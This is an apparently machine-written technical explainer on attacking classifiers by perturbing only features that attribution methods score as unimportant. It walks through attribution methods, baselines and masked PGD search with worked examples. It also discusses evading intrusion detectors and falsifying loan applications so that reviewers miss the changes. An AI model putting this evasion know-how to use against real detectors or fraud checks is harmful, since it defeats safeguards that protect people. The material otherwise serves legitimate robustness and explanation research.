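# Evading classifiers by changing the features an attribution method ranks as unimportant

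## What is the attack, and what does "non-essential" mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by what they show, loan applications into good and bad risks, or network connections into normal and hostile ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often only slightly, to make the classifier get it wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls making such inputs against a trained classifier an evasion attack. It lists the spam filters of 2004 among the early targets.

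An attribution method scores each feature of an input by its contribution to one decision of the classifier. In this evasion attack, the attacker leaves the highest-scoring features unchanged and changes only the others, which contributed little according to their scores. These changes can still flip the decision. Researchers have used the attack to test how robust a classifier is and whether the attribution scores can be trusted.

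### Scores, margins and gradients

Write the input as a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. In a small greyscale image these are pixel intensities; in a table they are the entries of one row. The classifier turns them into one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the lead of the correct class $y$ over its nearest rival:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

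If a classifier scores a photograph of a horse 3.1 for "horse", 2.4 for "cow" and 0.2 for "car", the margin is 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7. The attacker only needs to lower this margin below zero to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

The attacker uses the gradient of the margin with respect to the input to choose which way to change the input. This gradient is a list of $d$ slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the margin changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the classifier's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

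In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) give the example of a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. At (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, close to the correct answer of 0. Raising only the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, raises the output to 0.95, even though the inputs still round to (1, 0) and the correct answer is still 0. Such a small change is enough because the slope of the output is very steep at that spot. The slope is nearly flat close to (1, 0), so an attacker starting there would have to change the input much more.

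### Budgets and access

The change itself is the perturbation, $\delta$, and the budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size. Without a cap the exercise would be pointless, since anybody can turn a horse into a cow by pasting a cow over it. "Size" can mean several things, though. Take the perturbation $\delta = (0.3, 0, -0.4, 0)$:

- $L_0$ counts the changed features: 2.
- $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes: 0.7.
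- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line length: 0.5.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change: 0.4.

An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a common setting for images with 256 brightness levels, lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) points out that $L_\infty$ limits each coordinate independently, while $L_1$ sets a total that the attacker can divide unevenly among coordinates. If some features are frozen, an attacker under $L_\infty$ loses the allowance for each of them, but an attacker under $L_1$ or $L_2$ can use the whole budget on the remaining features, so the same restriction weakens the attack less.

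Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST puts a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. The attack described here needs gradients, so it is most naturally a white-box attack. An attacker without access can still build the adversarial example on a different classifier, and it sometimes fools the real target too. White-box access is a very generous assumption, which researchers make deliberately to test how a classifier performs in the worst case.

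### The attack in three steps

1. Score every feature of the input with an attribution method and rank the features.
2. Hold the top $k$, the influential features, at their original values.
3. Change the remaining features, with the gradient as a guide, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, put this in formal terms. Let $S$ be the set of influential features. They look for

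$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \in S$$

This minimum is the restricted robustness of the input when only the remaining features may change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a modern neural network, so Hsieh and colleagues find an upper bound on it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative search, and reset the frozen coordinates of $\delta$ to zero at each step. Any wrong label satisfies the formula, but the targeted version of the attack requires a particular one.

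Hsieh and colleagues wanted to evaluate explanations, not evade classifiers. If an attribution method has found the features that matter, the input should be hard to attack when those features are held fixed. A larger restricted robustness is therefore evidence for the method, and a small one means the ranking has missed something.

### Essential for what?

Hsieh and colleagues call the remaining features "irrelevant". Other papers use "low-importance" or "nonfunctional". "Non-essential" would cover all of these terms, although they have different meanings.

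An attribution method is meant to identify which features a classifier's score depended on. The result applies only to that classifier and the input being scored.

In another sense, a feature is non-essential if a person can recognize the input without it. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses this sense when it splits each image into foreground and background. In some of its experiments, the foreground is the outline of the main object. In others, it is every pixel whose predicted human attention is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest predicted values. Neither split uses the classifier under attack. One illustration adds strong noise, up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, to a photograph of bears. The bears are still easy to recognize when the noise is on the background, but the picture becomes ambiguous when the same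 amount is on the bears.

The last question is which features must stay for the input to keep working. It rarely comes up for photographs but is the main concern in work on network traffic. *IDSGAN* (2018), a system that generates altered attack records to test intrusion detectors, keeps the "functional features" of each attack category fixed, because a record without them no longer describes that attack. Even so, it alters records of traffic rather than the traffic itself. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) separates attacks that alter an actual object, such as a PDF file, and preserve what it does, from attacks that alter only the list of numbers extracted from it. The three steps above describe the second kind of attack, so a successful $\delta$ is a point in feature space that may not correspond to any working file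 or connection.

### A photograph and a network record

The three answers can differ widely. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that both did well at spotting horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. For a deep neural network, the attribution scores were highest on the horse and its rider. For an older design using Fisher vectors, they were highest in the lower left corner, on a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

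If the attack is run on a horse picture tagged with a line of text, the features that most influence the Fisher vector classifier are the tag's pixels. The attacker would therefore preserve the tag and be free to alter the horse, although a person looking at the picture needs the horse and not the tag. No single pixel is necessary for the file to function, because it remains a valid image as long as its values stay in range.

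Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a similar gap in ordinary neural networks, so it is not confined to old classifiers and flawed datasets. They kept 5% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and blacked out the rest. They chose the pixels by repeatedly masking those whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, a more laborious procedure than most attribution methods. The networks classified the remaining pixels about as accurately as the full images. Four people who tried the same task on a sample of 100 images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. The chosen pixels also differed between networks. One network scored 94.8% on the subsets chosen for it, but a separately trained network of the same design scored only 25.8% on them. A pixel that is influential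 for one network is therefore not necessarily influential for other networks or for people.

In a network record, the features that influence the detector, those that let an analyst recognise the attack, and those the attack needs to function can be three different sets. NSL-KDD, a public benchmark of labelled connection records, includes denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with connections to overwhelm it. Its fields fall into four groups: intrinsic ones such as protocol and duration, content, time-based traffic counts, and statistics about the receiving host. According to *Using EBGAN for Anomaly Intrusion Detection* (2022), the function of a denial-of-service record depends only on the intrinsic and time-based fields. A hypothetical detector might flag floods mainly from one of the host statistics, which would then be the influential feature, while an analyst might recognise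 the flood from the time-based counts alone.

Because of this mismatch, an attacker who freezes only the host statistic may change the fields that made the record a flood. If the detector then labels the record "normal", that label may well be correct, and the attack counts as a success without having fooled the detector. With images, a tight limit on the size of the change mostly prevents this, because a picture of a horse still shows a horse when every pixel is off by 8 levels. Such a limit doesn't protect tabular data, where a small numerical change in the protocol field can turn one kind of connection into another.

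Preserving function sometimes requires more than leaving certain fields alone, because the values of some fields constrain others. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists rules of this kind. A stored maximum must be at least the mean, the mean must be at least the minimum, and a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum. If the attacker leaves the maximum unchanged because it is influential, they may still change the mean but cannot raise it above the maximum.

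### From choosing what to change to choosing what to spare

Feature scores first entered this field as a way of picking what to change. In the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, the attacker wants the classifier to answer with a particular target class $t$. The Jacobian is the full table of slopes, with one entry for each pairing of a class score and an input feature. From it the attacker computes a number for each feature $i$:

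$$s_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \sum_{c \neq t} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

and sets $s_i$ to zero if raising the feature would lower the target's score or raise the total of the others. A high value marks a feature whose increase helps the target and hurts its rivals. (This is sensitivity towards a target, so it is not quite an attribution of the current decision.) Very few single pixels meet both conditions, and for that reason Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. They turned the best pair up to full intensity, recomputed the Jacobian and carried on until the label changed or they had used up 14.5% of the pixels.

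They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, trying to make it misread each of 30,000 images as each of the nine wrong digits. The attack worked in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. It limits how many pixels it changes (an $L_0$ budget), so it picks the ones that most affect the network's answer. People could see the changes but could usually still read the digit. Online participants named it correctly about 90% of the time as long as no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits.

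Attacks still benefit from targeting the influential features. Shirian and Vadaei gave more of a shared $L_1$ budget to the locations where the classifier's gradient was largest. Across ten pairings of a hardened classifier with a dataset, their attack's success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than that of comparable attacks, though a specialised $L_1$ attack still did better. An attacker who only wants to cause a misclassification with a small perturbation therefore has no obvious reason to avoid those features.

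Attackers spare the important features because somebody may be checking them. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a bank customer who falsifies a loan application. A human expert will look hard at the income and probably not at the number of pets, so the customer does better to lie about the pets, provided the classifier gives them any weight. Their method, LowProFool, follows the gradient towards the desired answer and penalizes each change in proportion to the feature's importance. It fooled the classifier about 95% of the time on three financial datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, a standard attack that looks for the smallest change. Ballet and colleagues treated discrete fields as continuous, so some of the falsified applications could contain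 values that no real form would. Sparing the important features and targeting them are both still in use as strategies on tabular data. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, lists LowProFool alongside a method that perturbs the most influential features.

LowProFool takes its importance scores from each feature's correlation with the correct label, not from the classifier. Ballet and colleagues used this correlation as a stand-in for what an expert would check, and the attack exploits the difference between it and what the classifier learned. Tong and colleagues also rely on human attention, to separate foreground from background, and allow much larger changes in the background. Both attacks are soft versions of the idea, since neither keeps any feature completely fixed. The three-step attack is stricter because it does not change the influential features at all, but it takes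 its ranking from the classifier. It therefore leaves the main object or the function untouched only where the classifier's influential features happen to cover it.

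## How do attribution methods score features, and what does a low score claim?

The attack starts by scoring every feature, which dozens of methods can do. Six common ones are the raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and Grad-CAM. They measure different things, so the same feature can rank first under one method and last under another.

A very small classifier is enough to show this. Suppose it has two features and its margin is

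$$m(x) = 2x_1 - 4x_2$$

The input is (1, 0), so the margin is 2 and the classifier is right. Many methods measure each feature's contribution against a reference input called a baseline. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the margin is 0.

### Scores from slopes

The raw gradient is simply the slope of the margin at the input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example the scores are (2, −4). One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all features at once, but computing them requires access to the weights. Saliency maps, an early form of this method, use the absolute value of the slope. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this hides whether a feature counts for or against the class.

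The raw gradient can also miss features that clearly matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that compares attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, gives the example of a model with one feature, $x$, and the output $1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993 and the curve flattens, which is called saturation. At $x = 1$ the slope is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look nearly irrelevant even though the feature produced the whole output.

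Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input gives scores of (1 × 2, 0 × −4) = (2, 0) and takes the same amount of compute. *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a 2020 paper on explaining language models, calls the raw gradient a measure of sensitivity and gradient times input a measure of saliency. A model may be very sensitive to a feature whose value contributed nothing to this decision. Saturation remains a problem because the method still relies on the slope at a single point.

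Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which deals with saturation by looking at slopes along the way. Let $x'$ be the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. In the example, the slopes are 2 and −4 everywhere and the changes are 1 and 0, so the scores are again (2, 0). For the saturated curve, integrated gradients gives the full 0.993. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

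Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, here 2 − 0 = 2. This property is called completeness.

### Scores from removal

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, doesn't need slopes. It puts one feature back to its baseline value and measures how far the margin drops:

$$o_i = m(x) - m(x \text{ with } x_i = x'_i)$$

Resetting the first feature lowers the margin from 2 to 0. Resetting the second changes nothing, because that feature was already at 0, so the scores are (2, 0). Anyone who can query the classifier and read its output scores can do this, but it takes one forward pass per feature, plus one for the original input. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, so people usually occlude patches instead. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath,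 2022) describes the original version, which slides a grey square over the image. It also reports that a more careful variant, which averages over plausible replacements for each patch, took 70 minutes per image on one standard network, even with a graphics processor.

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a payoff among players. Add the features to the baseline one at a time, in some order, and note how much each one changes the margin when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(T)$ the margin when the features in $T$ have their real values and the rest are at the baseline:

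$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Two features can be added in two orders. The first feature adds 2 in both orders and the second adds 0 in both, so their values are (2, 0). The exact calculation needs up to $2^d$ forward passes for $d$ features and is generally infeasible above about $d = 20$. SHAP is a family of methods that make it practical. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of feature subsets and needs only the classifier's outputs, while TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for models built from decision trees.

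### Scores from an inner layer

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called activation maps, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th map in a late layer, with $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over each map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

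This method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs access to the model's inner layers. It cannot score the two-feature example because that example has no activation maps. It is still used, for example as the default in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Two details of the formula matter for the attack. Taking the maximum with zero turns negative values into zero, so a region that counts strongly against the class gets the same score as a region that has no effect. The map is also coarse. If the layer has 7 × 7 cells and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image adds no real detail.

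The last two columns of this table follow Sarpong and Commey, who checked each method against a list of formal properties. Some entries depend on which variant of a method you treat as standard.

| Method | Scores at (1, 0) | Cost for one input | Access | Scores add up to the change from baseline | A feature the model ignores scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (2, −4) | 1 forward and backward pass | weights | no | yes |
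| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | 1 forward and backward pass | weights | only for linear models | yes |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 0) | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | weights | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | (2, 0) | $d + 1$ forward passes | outputs | no | conditional |
| Shapley values, exact | (2, 0) | up to $2^d$ forward passes | outputs | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | does not apply | 1 forward, part of a backward pass | weights | no | conditional |

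An attacker who can compute gradients for the later steps can run any of the first three methods. Occlusion and sampled Shapley values would also give a ranking to an attacker without access to the weights, but ranking the features is only the first step of the attack.

### Why the most sensitive feature scores zero

Four methods give the second feature a score of zero, even though the margin is twice as sensitive to it as to the first. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by $(x_i - x'_i)$, which is zero when a feature equals its baseline value, so the score is zero no matter how steep the slope is. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, which is 0. Occlusion replaces a 0 with a 0, and every bracket in the Shapley formula compares two identical inputs.

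A feature equal to its baseline scores zero by design. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement among the formal properties, under the name "missingness".

With $k = 1$, the attacker freezes $x_1$, which has all the credit, and raises $x_2$. At $x_2 = 0.5$ the margin is 2 − 2 = 0, and any further increase makes the classifier wrong. If $x_2$ were frozen instead, the attacker would have to lower $x_1$ by more than 1, so the feature ranked as non-essential needs only half as large a change.

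Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments. Capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000, so the first explains more of the final sum. But the second is almost ten times better for the next dollar. They call scores that measure contribution to the total global attributions and scores that measure the effect of a small change local attributions, and they name adversarial perturbations as a practical use of the local kind. When the attack ranks features with integrated gradients or Shapley values, it uses a global attribution to choose which features to freeze, then follows local slopes to change the rest.

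*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no method that gives each feature a single score can meet two requirements at once, even for linear models. The scores must stay constant wherever the model keeps the same slopes and intercept, and they must be enough to recover the output at any given input. A linear model of $D$ features has $D$ slopes and an intercept, and $D$ scores cannot represent all $D + 1$ numbers.

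A better baseline doesn't solve the problem either. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, deliberately uses the fact that a feature scores zero when it equals its baseline value. It defines a perfect baseline as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features responsible for the decision, so that those features get all the credit. By this definition, (0, 0) is a perfect baseline for the example, since the margin there is 0 and only $x_1$ differs. All the credit goes to $x_1$, but changing $x_2$ can still overturn the decision.

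### Black pixels and absent items

For images, the baseline is often completely black, which is meant to represent the absence of any signal (*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, 2026). Every black pixel then scores exactly zero under all four methods, and very dark pixels tend to score low. Hsieh and colleagues warn that explanations based on a black reference value often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. The dog then ends up among the remaining features, as the horse would in the photographs with a source tag.

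Handwritten digits are an even clearer case, because most of the image is black background. Hsieh and colleagues show a "2" that would become a 0, 8 or 9 if certain black areas were white. The digit is a 2 partly because those areas are black, and explanation researchers call such features pertinent negatives. With a black baseline, these areas get no credit. Yet the attack by Papernot and colleagues depended on pixels it could still brighten, most of which are black in these images.

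Other baselines have the same blind spot, but for different features. Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy of the image or an average image. But blurring doesn't change a pixel in the middle of a clear, even sky, so that pixel scores zero too. An average baseline has the same problem with inputs that are close to average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested integrated gradients on a model of Lorenz-63, a standard three-equation example of chaos, using the system's mean state as the baseline. Near the centre, all three variables appeared to have little importance.

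In binary data, a 1 usually means an item is present and a 0 means it is absent. Suppose a document is stored as 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one per vocabulary word, and 100 of them are "yes". With an all-zero baseline, the other 9,900 entries score zero, whatever those words would do to the classifier if they appeared. An attacker who leaves the 100 present words unchanged can only add new ones. The two-feature example works the same way if both features are binary. Removing the influential item lowers the margin from 2 to 0, a tie, while adding the absent item instead lowers it to −2 and changes the decision.

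### What a zero does guarantee

Most of the methods guarantee that a feature with no effect on the classifier scores zero. This is the dummy axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states it only in this direction. None of these methods guarantees the converse, that a feature with a score of zero has no effect, which is what the attacker or an analyst who trusts the ranking would like.

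The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues limits when a feature can score zero. If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The raw gradient fails this axiom because it can be zero where the output has saturated, even if the feature changed the output. The axiom doesn't constrain the scores of features that are already at their baseline values.

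A feature can also score zero when it is far from its baseline. For example, suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and outputs $x - x^2$. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 0 because the output is 0 at both points, and the positive slopes on the first half of the path cancel the negative slopes on the second. But the slope at $x = 1$ is −1, so a small change to the feature still changes the output. Occlusion can give redundant features a score of 0. If the output is the larger of two features and both are 1, resetting either one alone to 0 changes nothing, so both score 0, even though resetting both reduces the output to 0.

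The attack changes many features together, so it would help if the scores of the remaining features could be added up to predict their joint effect. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of every group of $n$ features to sum to the change in output when the whole group moves to the baseline. They prove that the methods they compare, which include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, have this property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. Even then, the sum predicts only the effect of moving features to the baseline, while an attacker can move them anywhere within the budget. In the two-feature example, the model is linear and the sum is correct, but it describes a move from 0 to 0.

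Sarpong and Commey list mistaken readings that they say have appeared in published applied work. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. In the example, the second feature's score is 0, but raising that feature by one unit changes the margin by −4.

### The set depends on the tool

Four of the methods agree on (2, 0) because they always agree on a linear model with a zero baseline, so their agreement shouldn't be reassuring. Ancona and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, and the Shapley calculation reduces to the same product of slope and value. The methods can differ once features interact. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

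A single method can also rank the same features differently when its baseline changes. If we keep the margin $2x_1 - 4x_2$ and the input (1, 0) but move the baseline to (0.5, 0.5), the distances become 0.5 and −0.5, and integrated gradients gives (1, 2). The second feature scores 2 because it is below its baseline value and lowering it raises the margin. It now ranks first, so the attacker with $k = 1$ freezes it. The change needed to fool the classifier then rises from just over 0.5 to just over 1, which makes the same classifier look twice as robust.

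Sarpong and Commey give a similar example in which the output is $x_1x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from its baseline value. They regard both results as correct answers to different questions, and think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is right. That seems fair for explanation, but for the attack it means that "non-essential" has no meaning unless the method and baseline are specified.

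Researchers have tried to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several approaches, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. With this method, a black pixel scores zero only if it is also black in every baseline or if the contributions from the baselines cancel. The corners of digit images may well be black in every example, so they would still score zero.

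Shapley values also depend on how an absent feature is defined. The interventional version replaces the absent feature with a reference value and leaves the others alone, which can create combinations that never occur in real data. The conditional version averages the classifier's output over inputs that match the features already known. Suppose the classifier uses a customer's age and ignores the birth year, which is stored in another column. The conditional version still gives the birth year credit, because knowing it reveals the age. An attacker using that ranking could waste one of the $k$ places on a feature that the classifier doesn't use.

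The set of low-scoring features can also depend on which output is explained. Most explanations cover only the correct class's score, but the attack's success depends on the margin between that score and a rival's. If the correct class scores $2x_1$ and its rival $4x_2$, the margin is $2x_1 - 4x_2$, as before. But the raw gradient of the correct class's score alone is (2, 0), so the one method that had given the second feature a nonzero score now gives it zero.

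### From a ranking to a frozen set

When some scores are negative, which features count as the top $k$ to freeze depends on whether they are ranked by signed or absolute value. For the raw gradient scores (2, −4), the first feature ranks higher by signed value and the second by absolute value. Freezing the top features by signed value protects evidence for the current class but leaves evidence against it open to change, while using absolute value protects both kinds of evidence.

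There is no standard value of $k$. Hsieh and colleagues either leave it to the user or try many values, plotting the restricted robustness against $k$ and using the area under the curve to measure how good the ranking is. For a fixed ranking, the true curve never goes down, since every perturbation possible with $k + 1$ frozen features is also possible with $k$. The attack is unrestricted at $k = 0$, and at $k = d$ there is nothing left to change. A success rate reported at a single small $k$ may therefore be a poor measure of the ranking. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, freezing the top 5% of the values still leaves the attacker about 143,000 to change.

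Ties can make the choice of frozen features partly arbitrary. In the document with 100 words present, at most 100 entries have a non-zero score. If $k$ is 500, at least 400 of the frozen features are tied at zero, and the choice among the tied features may depend only on the order of the columns.

The value of $k$ also depends on what counts as a feature. A colour pixel is three numbers, and an attacker could freeze one of them and change the other two. In a table, a field such as "protocol" often becomes several yes-or-no columns, and freezing only one of those makes little sense. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state how they group features, because scores for single pixels and scores for patches are not directly comparable. Grouping also affects the attack, since freezing 100 pixels scattered over an image restricts the attacker very differently from freezing 100 pixels in one Grad-CAM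 blob. Freezing either set does not guarantee that the decision will hold. That would require a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that provably fixes the decision.

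## How does the search over the remaining features work?

With the ranking done, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the decision while the influential features, $S$, stay frozen. The size of that perturbation is the restricted robustness. Features usually have a valid range as well, such as 0 to 1, which adds a condition to the search:

$$x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

This is the simplest constraint that may apply to the features. If no allowed change produces a wrong answer, the restricted robustness is infinite.

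Finding the exact minimum change that flips the label is NP-hard, as Hsieh and colleagues note, so attackers usually start with the easier question of whether any change within a given budget $\varepsilon$ flips it. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call attacks on this question "fixed-budget" and attacks that look for the smallest change "minimum-norm". PGD is a fixed-budget attack.

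### One run of masked PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test of robustness. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better. With a mask for the frozen features, a run goes like this:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$, or with random values inside the budget for the remaining features only.
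2. Compute a loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and set its entries for the frozen features to zero.
4. Move $\delta$ a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Reset the frozen coordinates of $\delta$ to zero and bring the rest back into the budget and the valid range.
6. Check the label. Stop if it is wrong; otherwise return to step 2 until the allowed number of steps runs out.

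The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The main alternative is the negative margin, $-m$, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

For an $L_\infty$ budget, the step uses only the sign of each slope. If $M_i$ is 0 for a frozen feature and 1 for a remaining one, the whole update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\bigl(\delta + \alpha \, M \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\bigr)$$

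where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\Pi$ is the projection in step 5. Every remaining feature with a non-zero slope moves by the full $\alpha$, however gentle the slope is. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead, so that steeper features move further but the step as a whole always has length $\alpha$.

The projection is easy for $L_\infty$. *SRAP* (2026), a method that perturbs face photographs to protect them from face-swapping, combines the budget and the valid range into one pair of limits per feature:

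$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i)$$

A nearly black pixel of 0.02 with a budget of 0.03 can go down by 0.02 or up by 0.03, because its value can't fall below 0. (SRAP also uses a mask, but does the opposite and keeps only the changes at the most sensitive locations.) Under $L_1$ or $L_2$, clipping to the valid range and then shrinking $\delta$ to fit the budget only approximates the true projection. The approximation seems good, since Shirian and Vadaei replaced such a sequence with the exact projection in their $L_1$ attack and the success rate hardly changed.

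The mask adds almost no computation. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) treats the masked search as ordinary PGD with a projection onto a smaller allowed set. With $L_\infty$, the attacker can zero the frozen entries at any point, because signs and per-feature limits treat each coordinate separately. The order matters with $L_2$, where normalising the gradient before zeroing the frozen entries makes each step shorter than intended. In the example with $m = 2x_1 - 4x_2$, the gradient of $-m$ is (−2, 4). Scaled to length 0.1, it becomes about (−0.045, 0.089), and after zeroing the first entry the step is only 0.089 long. The step shrinks much more when the frozen features have the steepest slopes.

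A feature in the mask can also be a group of numbers, such as the vector that represents a word. For a sentence classifier, Hsieh and colleagues froze the vectors for the top five words and let PGD change the vectors for all the other words. The altered vectors need not correspond to any real word, so this tests the classifier without producing a sentence anybody could type. Other variants replace the hard mask with a weight for each feature, or give the object and the background of a picture separate budgets.

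### A run by hand

In the earlier example, $m = 2x_1 - 4x_2$, the search starts at (1, 0) with $x_1$ frozen. The slope of the loss $-m$ with respect to $x_2$ is 4 everywhere, so its sign is always positive. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step raises $x_2$ by 0.1, and the margin after $t$ steps is $2 - 0.4t$.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
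| Margin | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The two classes tie at step 5. The margin becomes negative at step 6, and the run stops with a perturbation of size 0.6.

This assumes a budget of at least 0.6. With a budget of 0.3, $x_2$ reaches 0.3 at the third step, and the projection undoes every later step, so the margin stays at 0.8 however long the search continues.

Any change above 0.5 is enough, but the search stopped at 0.6 because it moved in steps of 0.1. With steps of 0.01, it would have stopped at 0.51, after 51 steps instead of 6.

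### From one budget to the smallest change

To estimate the restricted robustness, the attacker repeats the run with different budgets. Binary search is the obvious way to choose them. In the example, suppose the attacker already knows that a budget of 1 works. A budget of 0.5 fails because it only produces a tie. A budget of 0.75 succeeds, and the run stops at 0.6, so the attacker next tries 0.55, halfway between 0.5 and 0.6. That succeeds, and so does 0.525. After these four runs, the attacker knows that the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.525.

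Hsieh and colleagues estimate restricted robustness this way, using 100 PGD steps per run and an $L_2$ norm. Cinà and colleagues also search over budgets, to compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports the smallest successful budget for the opposite mask, which allows changes only to the top 5% of pixels.

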